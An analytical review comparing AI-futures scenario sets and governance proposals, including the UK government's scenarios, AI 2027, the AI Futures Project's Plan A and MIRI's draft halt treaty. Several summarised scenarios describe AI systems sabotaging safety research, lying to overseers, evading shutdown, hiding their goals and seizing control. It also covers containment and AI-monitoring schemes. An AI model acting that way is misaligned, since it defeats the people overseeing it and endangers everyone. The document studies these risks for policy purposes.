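In "A bright winter", the new system is only slightly more reliable than the old ones. AI shares collapse, start-ups close or become consultancies, and the largest companies survive. But AI remains useful, and open models keep prices low. Doctors learn to check AI's diagnoses, and people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations have good defences. No AI-designed biological weapon appears, partly because the software cannot simulate the necessary mutations and partly because international protocols have made biological supplies more secure. By 2029, people regard AI as an ordinary tool.

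In "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble works. The system can carry out long tasks reliably, and rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers to learn how it was done. Four months later OmniAI, an American company known for open models, has a comparable system. Its managers worry about misuse, so they publish the model without the software that turns it into an agent and add safeguards against harmful retraining. Programmers soon write their own agent software, and in December 2027 a research collective breaks the safeguards. Hackers use the uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. After a breach of thousands of American servers, the authorities shut down the infected machines at a cost of billions.

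NATO then turns its cyber defence centre into a round-the-clock coordination hub, and the EU gives its cybersecurity agency the powers of a supranational police force. The United States, the EU and China pass similar laws against publishing models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But the next global AI summit attracts mostly Western countries, and nobody can withdraw the models already online. Small businesses have to buy protection from the makers of closed AI systems. By mid-2029, the attacks have become permanent, and everyone guards against them.

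No government chooses between these endings, because they depend on whether a training run succeeds. A successful run contradicts the scenario's starting assumption that AI has reached a hard ceiling. The important decisions come later, when European governments decline to restrict open models because their public services rely on them, and few people take OmniAI's warnings about cybersecurity seriously. An official could use the story to identify defences that would help after either result, such as better protection for small companies.

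"Plateau" also shows that the Centre's treaty parameter leaves out weaker arrangements. The parameter is a yes only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to a binding framework that restricts the development of powerful models. The OECD framework and the matching laws would both be a no, because the framework is voluntary and the laws restrict only publication. Speed and concentration draw attention to companies, investors and the regulators who react to them. The treaty parameter adds a strong global agreement, but anything weaker appears only in the details of a story.

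### The UK government's six axes

The Government Office for Science built its first scenario set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts and published it in 2025. The team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones until 13 remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, the team worked with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It made job losses a separate uncertainty from AI adoption, bringing the total to six, and rewrote every scenario.

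Each scenario has a chart that scores it from 1 to 5 on six axes. The scale covers the range of outcomes that the team considered plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI that is much better than today's. A 5 for security means that systems behave as intended and misuse is limited, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers, so a large shape on the chart does not indicate a successful future. The scores given here come from the text, and the written descriptions of the charts sometimes differ slightly, for example by putting cooperation in "Augmented Growth" at about 4.

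| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 for lack of chips and specialised data, and AI shares fall. People use AI widely but give it little independence, partly because of legal and social objections. AI adds little to economic growth and mostly displaces junior staff. Cyberattacks are frequent, but defences generally keep up, and China is narrowing the American lead.

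Progress also slows in "Open Frontier", this time because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models nearly match closed ones, so many companies and countries compete and prices stay low. Attackers benefit as well, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Chinese AI becomes standard in most regions outside the United States and Europe, and Western rules have little effect on it there.

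In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of a remote worker's job, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people in charge. Overall unemployment stays stable, wages rise and the economy booms. Several American companies lead. Accidents have prompted much better safety techniques and shared standards among allies.

AI is equally capable in "Transformation Economy", but employers use it to replace people, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves the country as a result. The systems generally do what their operators intend.

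In "Take-Off", automated research produces AI that outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls the best systems, and China has nationalised its AI industry. In the rush to stay ahead, officials dismiss signs that the leading system has acquired its own goals. The AI already controls critical systems and hides its intentions well.

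Whether AGI arrives in the scenarios depends on the definition. The glossary defines it as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks, a standard that "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" all meet. An annex cites a stricter definition, the ability to perform any cognitive task a human can, and only "Take-Off" comes close. The Government Office for Science advises officials not to fixate on the threshold, since AI could transform society before reaching it. Each scenario runs to 2030, with a short outlook to 2040. The scenarios have no common test of success, because a health department and a defence ministry would want different things.

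### What the UK scenarios say about cooperation

The highest score for cooperation means that countries still compete and build military AI but agree on shared standards, and that the supply of chips and other inputs is fairly stable. A score of 1 means that rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict. The five scenarios average 2.4, and only "Augmented Growth" scores above 3.

Even in that scenario, compliance with the international rules is only partial. The EU, the Five Eyes intelligence allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) and other partners have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Nobody can easily confirm that other countries are following them, and suspicion is growing that some are not. The Government Office for Science expects competition led by the United States and China to continue. It lists universal support for industry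 safety standards as a possible "shock", something officials do not expect but should consider.

The relationship between cooperation and safety is less clear. According to an annex, no country can guarantee the security of AI alone, because that requires international standards. Yet "Transformation Economy" scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation. This conflict is partly resolved by the scenario's description of safe techniques as hard to enforce globally, but a country could apparently still have mostly reliable AI with very little international agreement. Comparing the scenario with "Augmented Growth" does not show how much of the better result comes from cooperation, because the two have the same capability score but differ on the other five.

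The team left out any intervention by the British government so that departments could test their own policies. This is sensible for a tax or a training scheme but works badly for international agreements. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so the standards in "Augmented Growth" already imply that it has negotiated and signed an agreement. A diplomat who wants to know whether British efforts could bring about those standards would first have to remove them from the scenario.

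The six axes cover shared standards, export controls, military rivalry and access to foreign AI. They do not distinguish voluntary standards from those enforced by inspectors, and no scenario contains an international agency with power over AGI. International institutions can receive even less attention when departments adapt the set. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability, chose three of the five scenarios and reinterpreted global cooperation as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. This was reasonable for a health department, but it meant that much of the question about cooperation became one about procurement.

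All three organisations put rivalry between the United States and China near the centre of their work, and each has a scenario in which an accident or misuse prompts stronger controls. In RAND's set the accident leads to a treaty, and in the UK set earlier incidents lead to shared standards. None describes how rival governments might build an institution before something goes wrong, which the Millennium Project considers necessary.

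This agreement carries less weight because the teams did not work separately. Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support, advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised both the Centre and the British government. Staff from RAND and the Centre also worked together on *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a European preparedness plan.

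### One firm, one state or an international body

All three teams treat the concentration of AI development as a key variable, but a measure of concentration does not identify who is in control. The Centre for Future Generations' clear front-runner, for example, can be a private company, a government project or a multilateral consortium. RAND's one-actor row includes an American public-private partnership, the Chinese state and a few companies that lose control of their own systems. On the UK chart, "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" have similar distribution scores, 1 and 2, but two companies dominate the market in the first, while the American government and its partners decide who gets access in the second.

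When companies are in control, most of the damage to other countries is economic. In "Transformation Economy", British businesses can buy AI cheaply, but the profits go abroad and the jobs disappear. The Centre goes further in "Silicon blackmail", an ending of "Big AI", and asks what would happen if a handful of firms became too powerful for any government to challenge. Until then, the companies' home government could still break them up, tax them or block a release. A foreign government has less influence, though it may be able to regulate its own market.

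Competition law is no help against a foreign state. In "Take-Off", the American government uses the best systems first, the other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public waits several more months. Access depends on alliances, and a rival left out must decide whether to catch up, steal the technology or attack. State control also weakens one of the Centre's arguments for a clear front-runner, that a large lead makes it easier for governments to intervene. That may be true if the front-runner is a company, but if it is a government project, the officials who would intervene work for the government that wants to win.

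Neither RAND nor the British government wrote a scenario in which an international body controls AGI. The Centre's definition of a multilateral agreement allows "designated international companies" to develop powerful models while others may not. Much would depend on which countries belonged to the body. If China had a vote, access to the systems and inspectors in the data centres, it would have less reason to take the risks described in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". If the members excluded China, they could recreate the danger, as the licensing authority did in Wood's "Blindsided".

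The same concentration of AI chips can lead to different decisions depending on who owns them. Suppose one network of data centres holds 80% of the world's advanced AI chips, and a new system fails a safety test the day before its release. If a company owns the network, its directors compare the cost of a delay with the risk of lawsuits, and a regulator may be able to stop the release. If a government owns it, the defence ministry may argue for going ahead because a rival is only months behind. If an international agency owns it, the members have to vote, and the result could depend on whether a country that badly wants the system has a veto.

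## Scenarios written to recommend a course, 2025–2026

Two groups that fear human extinction have used scenarios to argue for a course of action, whereas RAND, the Centre for Future Generations and the British government mostly left officials to decide how to respond to theirs. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive, and in July 2026 it published a plan for delaying superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, wants a stricter halt and has drafted a treaty to bring it about.

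### One path and two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow one course of events almost month by month. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times, until they had a story they found plausible. RAND's writers, by contrast, knew how each story had to end before they began.

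In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve about 50% faster than they would without AI. China steals one of its models in February 2027, and in March OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than any person. In July, the company releases a model that outperforms its typical employee and announces that it has achieved AGI. In September, it has an AI that does AI research better than any person, and its algorithms are improving about 50 times faster than they would without AI. The plot depends more on the March and September milestones than on the July announcement.

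The September model, Agent-4, has learned to care about succeeding at its tasks rather than about the principles in OpenBrain's rulebook. It sabotages some of the company's safety research so that its successor will serve Agent-4 instead of people. The safety team notices, but its evidence is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

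The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few superficial repairs. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and gains control of much of the armed forces. By 2030, AI-run factories are competing with people for land, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

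After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its next systems are less capable but reason in English that people can read. The President uses a defence law to transfer most of five rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. With that advantage, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that follows orders, and by 2030 people are settling the solar system.

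### What the governments do

Washington passes up several chances to negotiate with China. By August 2027 American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, so China wants arms control, but American diplomats are not interested. In the race ending, China later offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and the President refuses because America is winning. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an inspectorate like the IAEA, but do nothing because neither government wants to appear to give in or trusts the available technology to catch the other cheating.

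Other governments have even less influence. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company interprets "deployment" as public release. In May 2027, the institute therefore still knows nothing about OpenBrain's latest internal models. In August, the US government gives Britain and its other Five Eyes allies limited access to one of these models, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause, but OpenBrain continues its work.

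In both endings, AI systems negotiate a treaty between the United States and China, but it leads to extinction in one and peace in the other. The two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will enforce the terms. In the race ending, Consensus-1 shares the goal of both countries' AIs, which is to get people out of the way. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal and the Chinese one has secretly betrayed its government. The treaty prevents a war, a coup follows in China, and a world government forms under the UN's name and American control.

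Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. The people in control are a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, some of whom have fantasised about taking over the world. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that this ending is not a recommendation, although they think slowing down was the better decision.

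### Testing a policy by writing the story

Another essay, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, explains why the group chose to present its recommendations as a story. It argues that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently.

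The common advice to beat China to AGI leaves open what America should do with its lead. If a scenario gives America a one-year lead and China declares an emergency and tries to catch up, the writer has to choose how America uses the year. It could sabotage the Chinese project, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until the lead is gone.

Legal liability might stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous product. In October 2027 of the earlier story, however, OpenBrain is using the dangerous model internally, and it fears losing to China much more than a lawsuit. The group accepts that liability could still be worthwhile as part of a larger package.

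The most useful example comes from the group's own drafting. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could code better than people. A robust agreement would need ways for each government to check how the other was using its chips, but much of that technology did not exist. The writers therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, earlier in the story. They also changed their real policy priorities. Wood's "The narrow corridor" has the same gap, because its governments promise monitoring that everyone can trust but the scenario does not include anyone developing it.

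Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, supports the same priority without using a scenario. He argues that near-term research and state policy can make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk, so a government could start this work before deciding what to sign.

The test is easier to pass than the Government Office for Science's wind-tunnelling, because the writer needs only one future in which the policy works. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction company for a blueprint, which should be necessary but not sufficient for winning the contract. A policy should also work in other plausible futures, partly because a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is.

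One reader objected that leaders do not always act in their interests. The reader argued that an insult on television could change American policy more than a shift in the balance of power, and that a writer who looks only for rational moves would leave it out. The group replied that a story may include irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it.

### From a deal to superintelligence in 2040

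The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", presents what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, government intervention delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo wrote the plan with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Reporting the launch on 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) stressed that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough to prepare.

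Scott Alexander co-wrote the 2025 scenario and contributed some text to the new one. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the new scenario's main assumption, that the American government makes only good decisions while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The scenario is therefore normative about the United States and exploratory about other countries.

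The story begins in the late 2020s, under much the same conditions as before. After a series of alarming new models, the American government concludes that it is losing control of events. If the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the President proposes a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, prefers an enforced tie.

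Neither side trusts the other, so the arrangement has to survive determined cheating. It has three parts:

- The two governments take control of new chips. Few companies can design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the governments order them to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
- They trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and customer records lead to many others. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of them.
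- They move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites". Each side's auditors install monitoring equipment there and check that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.

Research continues under these controls. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, say the deal bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell AI, but in the monitored centres and below a limit on capability. From the early 2030s, the two governments jointly raise the limit, and people everywhere can use the resulting systems. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the income, although they have little say in the rules.

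In the mid-2030s, the governments pause AI development at systems that match the most brilliant people, which would count as AGI under METR's definition. Nobody can yet prove that these AIs are trustworthy, so operators keep them contained. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying an AI out over the network would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people.

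Up to billions of copies then work on making superintelligence safe and on disease, economic growth and most other problems. Every citizen's annual dividend, adjusted for falling prices, rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Growth on this scale could itself cause an arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase by a factor of 1.25 every year, or about nine in a decade. The two governments therefore confine the new industries to zones that both can inspect.

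Around 2040, when researchers are very sure that the AIs share human goals, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to set policy. Alexander has superintelligence follow soon afterwards mainly to finish the story, and would be content to wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it. He describes about ten years of safety research during the pause, but a pause that starts in the mid-2030s leaves only about five years before the handover.

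### Why the plan does not simply wait

Arms agreements tend not to last. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before lapsing, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer pause also gives a hidden project more time to progress. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve, and once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a few university computers, inspectors will not be able to find everyone who does.

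*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of the plan, estimates that a well-executed ten-year version would have a 95% chance of leading to a great future. It puts the chance at 50% for a ten-year slowdown that simply capped computing power, with no exceptions for safety research, and at 20% for no slowdown. The first two estimates differ because of what people do with the time. Companies that can use capable AIs for safety research and choose safer but less efficient designs may reduce the danger more in five years than others would in ten.

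The 95% applies only if the plan goes well. Another co-author puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously deteriorates within ten years at about 50%. If every such failure reduced the odds to the 20% for no slowdown, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%. The actual chance could be higher, because the deal might deteriorate without collapsing, or lower, because a collapse would leave both countries with far more chips than before and a reason to race.

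The plan has an unusual precaution against such a race. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal fails, neither country can defend its centres, so each destroys its chips as it leaves and falls back on a smaller stock at home. This roughly preserves the balance of power from before the agreement. But in a crisis, a government might try to keep its most valuable equipment rather than destroy it. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host what might become military targets.

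### How likely a secret project is to succeed

A government that wanted to cheat would hide some chips and use them to build superintelligence first. Plan A gives such a project less than a 10% chance of success, according to a passage quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. To succeed, the project would have to stay undetected and make progress fast enough. The estimate applies only to Plan A's scenario, in which inspectors have traced nearly every chip. The group concludes that a secret project would not be worth starting.

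The numbers are small because hidden chips would be scarce. In the branch where China tries this, its project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia chip), or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate of 0.5% for the share a competent Chinese project could divert. The AI Futures Project thinks that even with the full 1.5% that inspectors might miss, the Chinese project would need more than a decade.

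The co-author's own estimate of the risk from secret projects is about 20%. This includes cases in which a project is only on course to overtake the deal and forces the other side to react, so it is not a direct correction of the lower figure.

The reader who quoted the passage thought that China would cheat anyway, because keeping America slow would be a victory even if the secret project failed. He misread 10% as the chance that China would try, when it is the chance that an attempt would succeed, but his argument does not depend on this mistake. A secret project that will probably fail can still be worth starting if the penalty for discovery is mild. Players in *Intelligence Rising* usually cheated on treaties, so negotiators should probably expect an attempt and set a severe penalty for discovery.

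It also matters how much a secret project could learn from everyone else. The plan favours publishing all training code and algorithms while keeping the finished models and some of the data secret. The co-author compares this with two arrangements that are more secretive.

| Arrangement | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Finished models that leak | Total progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
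|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Auditors release agreed findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors release almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The original labels the first column of figures as the share that stays protected, but each total is the average of the first two columns, which makes sense only if the first column is the share that leaks. On these estimates, publishing everything gives a secret project more than five times as much help as the most secretive arrangement does. The plan's reasons for accepting this are that outside scientists could then check whether the rules are sensible, and that chips are easier to guard than ideas.

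### MIRI's four scenarios and its draft treaty

In 2025, researchers at MIRI divided the possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the laws and technology needed to stop dangerous development, and then use it to halt together. In the second, the American government builds advanced AI itself and uses it to dominate the world. In the third, private companies develop AI with little government intervention. In the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

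MIRI attaches these scenarios to a list of research questions rather than developing them into stories with dates and characters. It judges each by the risk of losing control of AI, of terrorist misuse, of war between great powers, and of permanent authoritarian rule. *AI 2027* shows how one scenario might turn into another. It starts with private companies developing AI under little regulation, and in the slowdown ending development becomes a national project. It also includes American cyberattacks that slow Chinese research by as much as 40%. In Plan A, governments build something like MIRI's off switch but use it to control the speed of development.

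MIRI prefers the halt and has drafted a full agreement for it, with a commentary comparing its articles with those of existing treaties. Countries would trace and monitor AI chips, as in Plan A, and introduce the other rules in stages. The agreement would also restrict dangerous research, and it would last until people could build superintelligence safely.

| | *AI 2027* | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement |
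|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | A company announces it in July 2027 | AIs that match the most brilliant people, mid-2030s | The agreement concerns superintelligence |
| End year | 2030, with a glimpse of 2035 in the race ending | 2040 | None |
| Who builds it | OpenBrain, with a Chinese rival close behind | Existing companies in monitored data centres | Nobody during the halt |
| Institution | A committee of officials and executives, then a treaty between AIs | A joint US–China system of regulation | An international agreement |
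| Where the institution comes from | The story | The story, but with a wise American government assumed | Assumed |
| Test of success | People remain in control | Safe superintelligence with widely shared benefits | No catastrophe |

A diplomat could object to a particular article of MIRI's draft treaty, which isn't possible with a story. But a treaty does not describe what China would do if, in the eighth year, its economy were weak and a general proposed restarting research. The two documents would be more useful together. MIRI could write a scenario in which its agreement survives for 30 years, and the AI Futures Project could have lawyers turn its deal into clauses.

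### Critics who want a stricter halt

The AI Futures Project includes a long halt in its scenario as "Plan S" and takes it seriously, but the co-author ranks it below Plan A because the deal could break down. If the chance of failure were 50% over ten years, or about 6.7% a year, and that rate stayed constant, a 25-year halt would have about an 18% chance of lasting (0.5^2.5). A supporter could reply that the rate might be lower for a complete halt, because its rules are simpler and governments frightened enough to adopt one might also be more determined to keep it.

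In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that controls on data centres would fail because a researcher might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on ordinary hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the teaching and publication of advanced AI research, as the United States has done with military radar. He put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the major laboratories kept making progress in roughly the way they do now.

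The group replied that such censorship would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but said it would consider a stricter version if governments became willing. Another participant raised the more serious objection that if only Washington and Beijing knew the efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly on a few computers, and neither could check on the other. The critic admitted that extinction would probably follow within three years even then, but said he mainly wanted to delay the discovery.

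A contributor from Lightcone, which also worked on the project, preferred to limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A instead allows more chips and holds back algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but cannot retrieve an idea once it has leaked. Limiting chips would leave less hardware for a sudden race if the deal failed, but also less for safety research, which the co-author considers the main purpose of the slowdown.

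The two camps also disagree about what a long halt would be for. One supporter of a halt wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve problems that may be far beyond today's researchers. One Plan A author replied that enhancing most of the population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. If AIs at the level of human geniuses can work out how to make superintelligence safe within a decade, Plan A makes better use of an agreement that may not last. If the problem is much harder, the world would reach 2040 under the plan with dangerous systems and no solution, and the plan would then depend on governments extending the pause.

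### Whether governments would do it

A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that politicians would get past the plan's stranger parts, which include speculation about how AIs might bargain with one another. The plan is also very long and has no official summary. An admirer who wrote an unofficial *Executive summary* called the plan inaccessible to all but the most committed readers. Alexander replies to doubts about political will with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real change happens in a crisis, when politicians adopt whatever plausible plan is already available.

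That is a good reason to write the plan, but it does not show that the plan is likely. The group worked hard to explain why China would agree but assumed that America would. No team in *Intelligence Rising* accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deployment, and in *AI 2027* Washington refuses to negotiate. A version in which the American government also behaved naturally would be a harder test.

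Later in the story, political will comes partly from AI forecasters, which voters and politicians consult and which persuade them that the recommended policies will work. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials lose control because they trust an AI adviser that seems wise and helpful. Plan A has far better safeguards, but its governments still take advice from AI systems on how to regulate such systems.

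Enforcement also has technical gaps. A reader of the group's blog expected new kinds of computer to run today's most advanced models on about 20 watts in the early 2030s. If he is right, counting large data centres will stop working as a means of enforcement before the story ends. The plan is meant to finish within a few decades partly because better hardware would eventually defeat inspectors. According to Harack, governments are also unlikely to accept detailed inspection of mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons. A deal about data centres could therefore hold while both armies continued to deploy military AI.

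### Power, delay and doubt

Another reader feared that the plan would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all computing in real time, which worried him at least as much as superintelligence. The co-author's article partly answers this concern by arguing that if companies had to publish their algorithms, anyone with enough money could enter the market, so AI might become an ordinary industry with suppliers in many countries. Each country could have its own regulator, and outside researchers could expose a company that had secretly programmed an AI to be loyal to its owners.

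This would reduce the power of the companies more than that of the two governments, which would still set the limit on capability and control the supply of chips. A country that objected could lose its access to chips. Alexander describes the other members' vague status as "a nice gesture", because no other country can do much with AI alone. A government in India or Brazil would probably want a vote, or at least a right to check the inspectors' work.

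People who want faster AI development object to delaying its benefits. Alexander expects the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen to complain, but he thinks Plan A would deliver more than they are asking for. Their forecasts might include economic growth above 10% a year in the 2030s and a cure for cancer by 2050, while Plan A has growth above 100% and the cure by 2035. A ten-year delay looks worthwhile if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and could kill everyone.

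The comparison depends on the group being right about how powerful AI will become. Critics have reason to doubt its economic forecasts. One reader thought the authors knew too little about how engineers build robots and factories, and found their dates for automating all human work absurd. If progress slowed on its own, governments would have built an expensive system of controls and delayed useful products for little benefit. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of the plan matters.

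Other readers accept that AI may become very powerful but not that it is especially dangerous. One wrote that thousands of years of history show that people are the real danger. This counts against relying on the two most powerful governments to run Plan A's controls. It is not a strong argument against Plan A itself, because a superintelligence that obeyed dangerous people would also be a reason for controls.

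The case for a pause is weakest when the pause would come too early. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly timed pause could use up public support, waste a lead over less careful developers, and teach researchers about systems that soon become obsolete. A government that is unsure about the danger could fund verification technology and keep better records of where chips go, which would cost much less than a pause. Waiting to start that work until it was sure would be unsafe, because the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to build, while in *AI 2027* OpenBrain takes six months to go from an AI that codes better than people to one that does research better than people.

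## Why the outcomes of different exercises are hard to line up

The same group wrote *AI 2027* and Plan A, yet AGI arrives in July 2027 in the first and in the mid-2030s in the second. Part of the gap exists because governments in Plan A deliberately slow development. The rest comes from what the writers count as AGI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI when a model outperforms the company's typical employee, whereas the Plan A systems of the mid-2030s match the most brilliant people. Comparing exercises requires separating differences in the events from differences in how the writers describe them, and the date of AGI is one of the easier cases.

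### The six facts

In the table, "gap" marks a missing fact, and "none" marks something that the writers left out or left open.

| Set | Definition of AGI | Horizon | Who builds it | Governing institution | Assumed, or a result of the story | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | "Radically transformative AI", as one agent or a suite of services | None | American and Chinese teams | Whatever the players negotiate, mostly national | Story | Each team's own victory conditions |
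| Kilian and colleagues | Varies, since capability and generality are variables | Gap | Varies | Varies | Assumed, as one of the conditions | Experts' ratings of security and stability |
| Glenn's three sketches | Solves new problems about as well as people, with goals that people set | None | States and companies | A UN agency in one, a treaty without enforcement in another | Story | Superintelligence benefits humanity |
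| Wood, February 2024 | None | From 2025 to an open date | Nobody, or a licensing authority | An EU law, a UN assembly, the authority or a declaration | Story | Human survival |
| Wood, June 2024 | Gap; the race is for superintelligence | End of 2035 | Secretive developers | Pledges that nobody enforces | Story | Human survival |
| Millennium Project, Phase 3 | Matches or exceeds people across most cognitive domains; gap for each author | 2035 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
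| Pavel and colleagues | Any intellectual task that humans can perform | None | One state, a few companies or many actors | National programmes, alliances or a treaty | Chosen to fit the outcome | US power relative to other countries |
| Centre for Future Generations | None; the dividing line is AI that could triple the speed of AI research | 2029 to 2032 | Companies or state projects | A binding agreement in some stories, weaker rules in others | Agreement assumed, weaker rules from the story | None |
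| Government Office for Science | Human-level or better at most cognitive tasks | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | A few companies, many developers or a state partnership | Shared standards at most | Assumed, as a score for cooperation | None |
| *AI 2027* | A company's announcement | 2030 | OpenBrain, with a Chinese rival | A committee, then a treaty between AIs | Story | People remain in control |
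| Plan A | AIs that match the most brilliant people | 2040 | Companies in monitored data centres | Joint US–China regulation | Story, with a wise American government assumed | Safe superintelligence with shared benefits |
| MIRI's draft agreement | None; it concerns superintelligence | None | Nobody during the halt | An international agreement | Assumed | No catastrophe |

The Millennium Project's announcements do not describe the plots of its five scenarios, so there is little to compare with the other scenario sets. No two of those other sets use both the same definition of AGI and the same end year.

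### One machine, two verdicts

The exercises define AGI differently. The AI in the British scenario "Augmented Growth" is AGI by the British glossary but not by the definition Pavel and colleagues use at RAND, because it still can't do some intellectual tasks. The Centre for Future Generations would instead ask whether the system could make AI research three times faster. RAND's own definitions also differ. Its 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, a lower bar than the one in RAND's report from nine months earlier.

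Such wording can greatly affect forecasts. The RAND review gives two medians from a survey of AI researchers: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so some of the 69-year gap must be the time employers would take to adopt them. Some of it probably comes from how the questions were phrased, since different framings of a single definition shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

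An obvious remedy is for scenario writers to share definitions based on capabilities that somebody could check. The Centre for Future Generations has written several. Its "economically useful agents", for example, must reliably plan and carry out clearly defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs, and must reach roughly human level on named tests. Definitions like these make some comparisons possible without the word AGI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI in early 2026 and about 50 times as fast by September 2027. The story therefore crosses the Centre's threefold line somewhere between those dates, whatever the company announces in July. (The match is rough, because the Centre measures the whole research process and OpenBrain's figures cover only algorithms.)

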